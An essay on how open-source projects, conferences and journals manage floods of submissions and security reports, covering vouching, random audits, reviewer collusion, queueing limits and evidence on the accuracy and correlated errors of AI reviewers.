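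When a submitter has no track record, an institution can rely on someone else to vouch for them. arXiv asks many first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established author in the field. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a system in which a project's trusted members approve newcomers before they can contribute. Members can also denounce people, and projects can use each other's lists. These schemes make new accounts much less useful to banned people, who need a new sponsor as well as a new email address. They work best if sponsors lose something when their choices turn out badly, because otherwise sponsors have little reason to be selective.

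People without contacts have the most trouble finding a sponsor, and other entry rules can also shut people out. In October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, a large Reddit forum, banned AI projects and added other requirements. According to Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, those requirements also shut out developers who work alone and people who don't speak English.

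Godot chose a milder restriction. People with three or fewer merged changes need permission before they propose a new feature or a major reorganisation of the code, but they can still fix bugs and write documentation. This lets newcomers earn trust with work that takes little time to review. AI weakens the test somewhat, because a few small fixes now take much less effort. Projects that need more protection should require a record of answering reviewers' questions and fixing earlier mistakes, which is harder to produce in bulk.

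Reputation does the least harm when it affects how soon someone reads a submission rather than whether anyone does. A project could read submissions from established contributors first and set aside, say, a fifth of its reviewing time for those from strangers, picking at random if there are too many. Strangers would wait longer, but the project would still find new contributors like Sintonen.

### Checking people the gate trusts

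Once a contributor has a good enough record, the reviewers may accept their work unread. The contributor then has a reason to become careless, and game theorists study this situation as an *inspection game*. Let *g* be what a trusted submitter gains by sending bad work instead of doing it properly, and *P* the value of the trusted status that they lose if a reviewer catches them. If a check catches a share *s* of bad submissions, the submitter is better off doing good work when the share of submissions that reviewers check is greater than

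$$\frac{g}{s\,(g+P)}$$

With *g* = 1, *P* = 9 and *s* = 0.9, reviewers need to check just over 11% of submissions. If the status is worth only *P* = 0.5, because the submitter could easily get it back under another name, reviewers need to check 74%. So random checks can be rare only if submitters earn trust slowly and lose it quickly.

When checks work, they find nothing, so a tired review team will start to skip them. Suppose each check loses 1 unit and each bad submission accepted loses 20, as in the earlier examples. A team that decides day by day will check only if more than about one in 18 trusted submissions is bad, since 20 × 0.9 ÷ 18 is 1. Submitters who notice will send bad work about that often, and the team will lose an average of 1.1 units per submission, slightly more than if it read everything. A team that commits to checking a random 12%, and keeps doing so when it finds nothing,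 loses only 0.12. Letting a program choose which submissions to check is safest, because nobody then has to decide to be suspicious of a colleague.

This arithmetic fails against an attacker. If the gain from one bad submission is 1,000 instead of 1, the formula gives a share of 110%, so even checking everything would not deter them. The best-known such attack was on xz, a compression library that many Linux systems use. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years and became a co-maintainer. In early 2024 the account published two versions with a hidden backdoor, which could have let its owner run commands on other people's servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it because logins were taking half a second too long. Some of the malicious code was only in the release files, so a reviewer who read every change to the public source code would have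 missed that part.

Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, uses the xz case to criticise the rules that projects adopted in 2026, including a GitHub setting that lets maintainers accept proposed changes only from collaborators. Such limits reduce the number of poor submissions from strangers. But the malicious releases of xz came from an account that was already trusted, as did those of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through JavaScript packages in 2025. Chiang thinks projects lack reviewers and proper control over permissions. For a dangerous step such as publishing a release, projects should require a second person's approval, whatever the first person's record. An impostor could still succeed, but only by deceiving or recruiting that second person.

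AI may make patient impostors more common, because it reduces the work of building a record of useful contributions under several names at once. That is a reason to give less weight to the length of a record and to limit what any single trusted account can do.

### When reviewers control who may submit

Reputation is harder to use fairly when a submitter's competitors award it. ICLR, for example, limits authors without a qualified reviewer to one paper, and people qualify as reviewers by getting papers accepted. Authors with three or more submissions must review at least six papers, so they may be scoring their rivals. A low score can get a rival's paper rejected and help limit how many papers the rival can submit to the next round.

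*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li et al., 2026) simulated 6,660 conferences of up to 10,000 people who both write and review papers. When reviewers were honest, two committees would have disagreed on 27% of decisions, close to the 23% at NeurIPS in 2021. The researchers then let some reviewers mark down competitors (sabotage) and let groups of allies give each other top scores (collusion).

Collusion mostly changed which papers were accepted. For every 1% of reviews that were dishonest, it altered 4.4% of the accepted list, compared with 0.7% for sabotage. Sabotage did more damage to the scores, reducing their correlation with quality by 0.20. The two also reinforced each other. Pushing out a rival's paper frees a place for a paper that would otherwise be rejected, and that paper is 20 times as likely to benefit a member of a ring of 20 as a lone reviewer.

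The size of the conference can protect it. If each paper has *R* reviewers, chosen at random from *A* − 1 other people of whom *m* are the author's allies, the chance that at least one ally reviews it is at most

$$E=\frac{Rm}{A-1}$$

If a conference randomly assigns each paper four reviewers from a pool of 10,000 that includes 19 of the author's allies, the chance that at least one ally reviews the paper is about 0.8%. An ally's high score changes the decision only about three times in ten, so collusion gets about 0.24% of the ring's papers accepted. But large conferences often let reviewers bid for the papers they want. If the conference grants each ally's bid with a 10% chance, at least one ally gets the paper about 87% of the time, however large the pool. If it grants 30% of these bids, collusion gets 71% of the ring's papers accepted. To keep the chance that an ally reviews the paper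 below 10%, the conference would have to grant fewer than 0.55% of allies' bids.

Linking an author's submission limit to their past scores made sabotage much worse. With a fixed limit of three papers per author, unscrupulous reviewers sabotaged 10% of the time, and the total value of the accepted papers was 1.5% lower than at an honest conference. When the limit rose and fell with an author's average score, they sabotaged 61% of the time and the loss was 13.5%.

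Newcomers suffered most from rules about who may review. Li and colleagues gave newcomers the same range of ability as established authors. When reviewing was honest, newcomers' acceptance rate per paper was 0.9 percentage points lower, but with sabotage and collusion the gap was 2.7 points. Letting people keep reviewer status for longer after an acceptance reduced the gap to 0.5 points when reviewing was honest, but widened it to 3.2 when it was dishonest. A committee that looked only at acceptance rates might conclude that newcomers' work was worse and restrict them further.

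The simulated reviewers cheat whenever it benefits them, the rings usually include a fifth of the people in each field, and the organisers check only 1% of dishonest reviews. Real reviewers are probably much more honest, so the simulation is better evidence about which rules are easy to exploit than about how much cheating to expect. It supports two precautions with little downside. A conference can give all authors the same limit, whatever their past scores, and it can assign most reviewers at random among those who know the subject, even if that means ignoring many of their bids.

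## Reviewer capacity and AI reviewers

Lenient filters, random checks and a fair hearing for newcomers all take reviewers' time, and a team can run out of it even when almost all submissions are sound.

### Why good reports take longer

In a 2024 account of curl's bounty programme, Stenberg wrote that his team usually dismissed a worthless report within a few minutes. Judging a correct report took more work, because the maintainers read up on the protocol, studied the code, tried the reproducer and questioned the reporter. They typically needed 36 hours to conclude that a report described a security problem. Agreeing on its severity was at least as hard, because reporters usually rated their findings several degrees more severe than the team did.

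After accepting a report, the maintainers have to write the patch and the advisory, find out when the flaw first appeared, and copy fixes into three older versions of curl that they still maintain. For the December 2026 release this meant 43 patches, according to Stenberg's weekly email of December 5.

In 2025, Stenberg estimated that three or four people spent 30 minutes to three hours each judging a report. That did not include fixing bugs, and most of the reports he had in mind were wrong. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, so at the same rate judging alone would have taken roughly 10 to 84 hours a week. Stenberg works about 50 hours a week on curl. If his six colleagues on the security team each had three hours a week, the team had 68 hours for everything. Halfway through one release cycle that spring, the team already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities to fix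 and write up.

Better reports can therefore reduce the number a team can handle. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week, a bad report takes one hour, and a good one takes ten, including the fix and the advisory. When 5% of reports are good, the average report takes 1.45 hours and the team can handle about 28 a week. When 60% are good, the average is 6.4 hours and the team can handle about six.

### How a queue grows

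The standard result for a simple queue is

$$\text{average time in the system}=\frac{1}{\text{capacity}-\text{arrivals}}$$

Capacity and arrivals are both rates, such as reports per week, and the time includes both waiting and work. The formula assumes that reports arrive at random and that the time spent working on each one has a standard deviation about equal to its average. It gives these results for a team that can handle eight reports a week.

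| Reports arriving each week | Average time to clear one | Reports open at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about a day | 0.3 |
| 4 | under 2 days | 1 |
| 6 | 3.5 days | 3 |
| 7 | a week | 7 |
| 7.5 | two weeks | 15 |
| 8 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The team would hardly notice growth from two reports a week to six, but going from seven to eight would leave it unable to keep up. Even at seven, about one report in twenty takes longer than three weeks if the team works through them in order.

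Small savings also matter most when a team is near its limit. At seven reports a week, a duplicate check that removes one report, or a colleague who can handle one more, halves the average time to clear a report. With six reports arriving each week, the team in the earlier example would clear one in about eight hours if 5% were good and in about four weeks if 60% were.

Working on the most serious reports first delays the others only slightly. Suppose one of the seven weekly reports is serious and the team drops everything else when it arrives. The serious report then takes a day on average, and the other six take eight days instead of seven. This works only if the team can recognise a serious report quickly. curl mostly can, since it could quickly rate over 90% of submissions as below HIGH. In December it put off 25 new findings from Anthropic's scanner, all rated LOW, until after the release.

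*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a journal whose capacity is its reviewers' total hours divided by the hours each manuscript needs. It calls the steep part of the curve a capacity cliff. Submissions to *Management Science* rose by 22% from 2024 to 2025. If a journal had been using 80% of its reviewers' time, a rise of that size would make the average decision take about eight times as long. The journal could avoid the delay by using fewer reviewers per manuscript or asking for quicker reports, but then it would make more mistakes.

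A full queue also changes which submissions are worth reading, because an hour spent on one keeps others waiting. In the earlier example, accepting a good submission gains 10 and accepting a bad one loses 20. If the reviewer makes no mistakes and the time spent reading is worth 1 on the same scale, a submission is worth reading when its chance of being good is between 10% and 95%. If the queue raises the value of that time to 4, the range narrows to 40–80%, and above about 6.7 no submission is worth reading.

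*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who use an author's reputation to estimate the chance that a paper is good. As writing takes less effort and attention stays scarce, readers ignore more of the unknown authors and accept work from more of the established ones without checking it. AI reverses this only if it reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing.

### Closing for a month

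The bluntest response to a full queue is to stop taking submissions. On June 15, 2026, Stenberg announced that curl would close to vulnerability reports in July, both by email and on HackerOne. Ordinary bug reports and pull requests stayed open, and customers with support contracts kept full service. The project also delayed its next release by two weeks to leave time for the reports it expected in August.

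A closure shortens the queue only if some of the reports it turns away never come back. At more than one report a day, about 30 could have piled up during the closure. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of August 8 that the first report arrived half an hour after reopening, but only seven came that week, one of them a real vulnerability rated LOW. He wrote on August 14 that the next week was also quiet, though one report came from someone badly misled by his AI.

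Nobody knows what happened to the rest. Some researchers may have lost interest, and others may have been on holiday. If 30 reports did go missing and 15% would have described vulnerabilities, four or five flaws stayed open longer than necessary. But seven tired people had a month's rest, and although that benefit is hard to measure, it may have kept some of them on the team. The respite was short, and in late October about ten reports a day arrived for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, and the team decided to handle its less serious vulnerabilities in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) called this the next step in a survival strategy and warned that it might not be the last.

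### More people and more money

Tarreau wrote that the Linux kernel's security team was getting five to ten reports a day, and that so many were correct that the team had to bring in more maintainers. Recruiting raises capacity directly, but everyone who joins a private security list learns about flaws that attackers could still use, so a team can add only people it trusts. Existing members also have to find time to train the new ones.

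Curl's public reports, introduced in October, avoid that limit because anyone can help. *Scrutinize our assessments* explains how curl labels each new report as awaiting assessment so that outsiders can find it. By November 21, curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year. Only 14 had contributed ten or more changes, and five of those were newcomers. Stenberg noted that volunteers often submitted fixes for reported bugs, but also that he was spending more time than usual reviewing their work.

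Some of that help was unwelcome. In early October Stenberg had seen no flood of AI-assisted pull requests, but by the 24th he described a steep rise over about a month. Some contributors sent long AI-written explanations and, he suspected, did not understand their own changes. curl now limits each person to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI.

Paid support secures developers' time more reliably than goodwill does. Stenberg wants companies that sell products containing curl to buy support contracts so that the project can pay more developers. Some already do, but he doesn't expect many more to follow. He admits he envies projects that got attention and then funding because of disastrous bugs. Contracts also give paying customers priority. In July, only they could have had an urgent problem dealt with. That seems fair to those who pay the maintainers, but a flaw in curl affects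 everyone who has it installed.

### Drawing lots for grants

Grant agencies can save effort on the hardest decisions by choosing at random. In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals, sometimes fund the best outright, and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a draw for its Explorer Grants since 2013, with a panel deciding only whether each proposal meets the criteria. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels can't choose between proposals.

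Supporters of a lottery argue that panels are poor at ranking competent proposals. Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health and reported in 2015 that better review scores were associated with more publications and citations. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the data in 2016 and found that, among roughly the top fifth of grants by score, the score was a poor predictor of productivity. Both analyses cover only funded projects, so neither can show what the rejected ones would have achieved.

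Choosing among the middle group by lottery loses little of the benefit of the panel's scores. Suppose an agency can fund 20 of 100 proposals, and scores follow a bell curve. It could fund the top 20, or fund the top 10 and draw the other 10 at random from the next 20. The second method loses about 7% of the advantage that the panel's scores have over random choice, and the panel no longer has to argue over the order of those 20.

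Using a model of funding contests, Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom argued in 2019 that lotteries should also save applicants effort, because extra polish does less to improve their chances. The evidence for this is weaker. In a survey of Explorer Grant applicants published in 2020, most said the lottery had not changed the time they spent applying. About 63% approved of a lottery for those grants, and 40% for other kinds.

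A lottery does not shorten the first reading of each proposal. It may also increase the number of proposals to read, because every acceptable one has a chance of being funded and AI makes acceptable proposals easy to write. A limit on applications per person is therefore more important for an agency that uses a lottery than for one that ranks proposals.

### What AI reviewers find

AI reviewers could raise capacity without any of these sacrifices, if they are good enough. The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that needed more than 28,000 people to judge its submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in the main review round in under a day, for less than $1 each. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in turn, and could run code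 and search the web. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The reviews were clearly labelled as AI-generated, gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest lead was for finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents thought AI reviews overemphasized minor issues and contained more technical errors than human ones. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

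Authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers, which means less because an AI review could not recommend rejection. Among reviewers and chairs, 49% agreed that the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said it changed their view of the paper. The pilot also gave everyone one more document to read, so it can't show whether AI reviews save time.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The table shows the average share of each reviewer's criticisms that were correct, and the share that were also significant and well supported.

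| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human but wasted less of the author's time on trivia. They were especially good at tedious work, such as reading the submitted code. Their unfair or mistaken criticisms usually came from ignorance of a field's customs or from careless reading. In one case, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that the research teams at CERN normally keep internal. In another, Claude criticised a paper for not correcting a known bias, although its methods section described the correction.

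All of these papers had already passed review at a leading journal, so *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measures how well AI criticises good papers but does not measure how well it can tell them from bad ones. Later models did not clearly do better on a benchmark built from the same ratings. Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39% of the most valuable human criticisms, compared with 38% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 raised fewer than GPT-5.2.

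A test with planted errors comes closer to measuring detection. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and ran twelve AI reviewing systems on them. The best system found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. The table gives the best result by any system for each kind of error.

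| Kind of error | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 91% |
| Inconsistencies and other general faults | 82% | 84% |
| Citations that misreport their source | 47% | 60% |

Instructions strongly affected how many errors the AI reviewers found. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found about 60% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini to 37% and Claude to 53%. One system that could download the cited papers never did so, and it caught only 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues built a system that had to read the cited papers every time, and it caught 47%.

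For most systems, fewer than 10% of all the faults they reported in the unaltered papers were clearly wrong. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of these complaints were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. An editor who rejected papers because of such complaints would turn away sound work.

### Why a panel of AI reviewers adds little

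If one AI reviewer is useful and costs a dollar, ten might seem better. Their value depends on how often they make the same mistakes. For *n* reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent reviewers who would give as much information is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If reviewers' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is 0 and ten reviewers count as ten. If ρ is 0.5, ten reviewers count as about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above 2.

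*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. With a correlation of 0.39 between them, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all be wrong together.

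Better models do not solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models to a panel of leading ones doubled the independent information, but the majority vote of the three strong models alone was still more accurate. Both experiments used short questions, and manuscripts may be different, but the evidence from the *Nature* papers points the same way.

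In that study, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 21.0% of the pairs of comments compared, while two human reviewers did so in 3.1%. (The detailed results give 20.9% and 3.4%.) Two reviewers can agree on a real fault, so overlap is not the same as shared error, but it does mean that a second AI reviewer mostly repeats the first. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, but replacing one human with one AI left the variety of comments almost unchanged.

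Shared errors matter even more when AI does both the quick filter and the full review. Suppose the filter would pass 20% of all bad submissions and the reviewer would accept 10% of them if it saw them all. If their errors are independent, 2% of bad submissions get through both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, nearly 9% do.

Human reviewers who all read the same AI review share its errors as well. In the model by Bhargava and colleagues, each reviewer's verdict is a weighted average of their own opinion and the AI's. The variance of the editor's final error is

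$$\omega^2 A+(1-\omega)^2\,\frac{E}{m}$$

where ω is the weight on the AI review, *A* the variance of the AI's error, *E* the variance of one reviewer's own error and *m* the number of reviewers. Extra reviewers shrink the second term and leave the first untouched.

One of their examples replaces three unaided reviewers with two who see an AI review and share the same total time. The AI is less accurate than any of the people. If the reviewers give its review a weight of 20%, the error variance falls slightly, from 0.476 to 0.463. With the same numbers, the two reviewers with AI beat the three without it only if that weight is between about 15% and 31%, and at 60% the variance is 0.82. Bhargava and colleagues want journals to supply the AI review themselves, let authors respond to it, and measure how much reviewers rely on it. An editor can't measure that when reviewers use their own AI tools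 without saying so.

### An AI referee that prefers agreement

Kuhle's model also covers journals that hand refereeing to an AI. For example, 100 papers might address a yes-or-no question that the AI gets wrong. Ten authors write with the AI and repeat its answer. The other 90 work independently, and 72 of them (80%) are right. A reader who counts all the papers finds 72 right and 28 wrong.

Now suppose that every paper must pass the AI referee, which accepts any paper that agrees with it and 30% of those that don't. It lets through all 28 wrong papers and about 22 right ones, so the published literature supports the wrong answer. The referee would have to accept more than 39% of the dissenting papers for the truth to win. In general, if a share *q* of independent papers is right and the referee accepts a share *r* of dissenting ones, the literature stays correct while the share written with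 the AI is below

$$1-\frac{1}{q(1+r)}$$

When *q* is 80%, the limit is 37.5% for a referee that treats all papers alike and zero for a referee that accepts only a quarter of the dissenting papers.

Kuhle suggests basing summaries of a field on preprints that no referee has filtered. He assumes a pessimistic referee, one that is equally likely to accept a dissenting paper whether the paper is right or wrong. A system that runs the code and checks the algebra should do better. The danger is greatest where nothing can be run or checked and the AI has to rely on its training.

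### More reports with less in them

Reviewers can use AI to avoid reviewing. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models authors who use AI for polish, reviewers who can submit an AI-written report without reading the paper, and an editor who can't easily tell the difference.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose an editor invites 100 people to review a paper. Accepting brings obligations that each person counts as a loss of 0.4, and a competent-looking report earns 1 in the editor's esteem. The effort of a careful review varies evenly among them from 0 to 1. Before AI, the 60 people whose effort is below 0.6 accept, and all of them read the paper. Then an AI report becomes good enough to earn 0.7. Everyone now gains by accepting, but only the 30 people whose effort is below 0.3 still prefer to do the work. The editor gets 100 reports instead of 60, but only 30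 are careful, half as many as before.

In the model, the best policy changes abruptly when an AI report earns a reviewer just enough esteem to make accepting a review request worthwhile. Before that point, the editor should accept a smaller share of papers. Afterwards, the editor should find and discard AI-written reports and accept a larger share. Removing empty reports makes polish count for more, so authors put more effort into it, and the higher acceptance rate compensates them. This part of the result depends on Hakobyan's condition that the reform must not leave authors worse off, which a real editor might ignore.

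The model treats an AI-written report as pure noise. The *Nature* study found that most AI criticisms were correct, so a journal would lose less than the model predicts. But reviewers who want to save effort are likely to use a short prompt, and the planted-error test shows how much that can weaken a review. An editor could run a good system once for each paper and ask reviewers only for what the system doesn't supply.

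### Every check sets a standard

*Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) separates two uses of automated checks. Integrity checks look for signs that a paper is not what it claims to be, such as plagiarism, invented citations or results that its own code doesn't produce. Other checks are meant to measure scientific quality, for example by testing whether the authors registered their analysis in advance or whether a result survives changes to the method.

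Quality checks depend on choices that experts disagree about. A robustness check, for example, repeats an analysis in many ways and favours results that hold up in most of them. Somebody has to decide which variations are reasonable, and a result can hold up in all of them because they share the same fault in the data. Hullman also gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of the solar system was simpler than its rival but at first less accurate, so a filter for accuracy would have steered attention away from it.

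Integrity checks are less controversial, but they can also impose a standard. The complaint about the CERN paper came from a reasonable general rule about publishing enough detail, applied to a field that works differently. Similarly, Anthropic's scanner used a lower threshold for vulnerabilities in curl than the project itself does.

The difficulty remains when a human reviewer sees the results, because the reviewer will pay attention to whatever the tool highlights, and authors will learn to satisfy its checks. In a blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Hullman argues that any such automated policy will be open to gaming, and that it would be a mistake to wait for one that isn't. She wants developers to state what each check detects, what it is supposed to be evidence of, how it should affect the decision and how authors are likely to respond.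 Human reviewers also apply unstated standards, but these vary from reviewer to reviewer, while one popular tool could impose the same standard on a whole field.

### Which tasks to hand over

Matching duplicates is a good task for AI, but it should only suggest matches. The *Nature* study compared criticisms using an AI judge that recognised 87% of the matching pairs and 97% of the non-matching pairs in a hand-labelled set. By September 2025, curl had received almost 600 reports, according to Stenberg. At that error rate, comparing a new report with all of them would produce about 19 false matches, so a person, or a second and more careful comparison, has to confirm each suggested match.

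AI can also run reproducers, rerun a paper's calculations and check that cited works exist. Checking whether a cited work supports the claim is harder, and the best systems missed 40 to 53% of the planted citation errors. A warning is therefore worth following up, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the citations are sound. In code review, AI tools work best after people have finished. Stenberg finds that curl's review bots can often still spot an issue or two then. Human reviewers are better at judging whether a change suits the project.

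AI reviewers are weakest at judging importance. The scanner overrated most of its 45 findings in curl, and people who commented on the AAAI pilot complained that the AI had trouble ranking problems by significance. In the *Nature* study, however, AI reviewers picked out significant faults more often than the best human did. But finding an important fault in a paper is different from deciding whether the paper is important, and Zubeldia and colleagues left novelty and significance out of their test because nobody has an answer key for them.

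Experts do not share a standard of importance. In the *Nature* study, two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but on its significance only 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on the significance of the same criticisms 57% of the time, nearly matching the experts' low rate of agreement with each other. Each project or journal therefore has to choose its own standard, and can later change it, as curl did in 2026.

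Handing routine tasks to AI may be enough to relieve a team near its limit. For example, the team with 40 hours a week receives six reports in that time, 60% of them good. If AI cut the time for a bad report from an hour to 15 minutes and for a good one from ten hours to eight, the team could handle about eight reports a week instead of six. The average report would take about three days to clear instead of four weeks.
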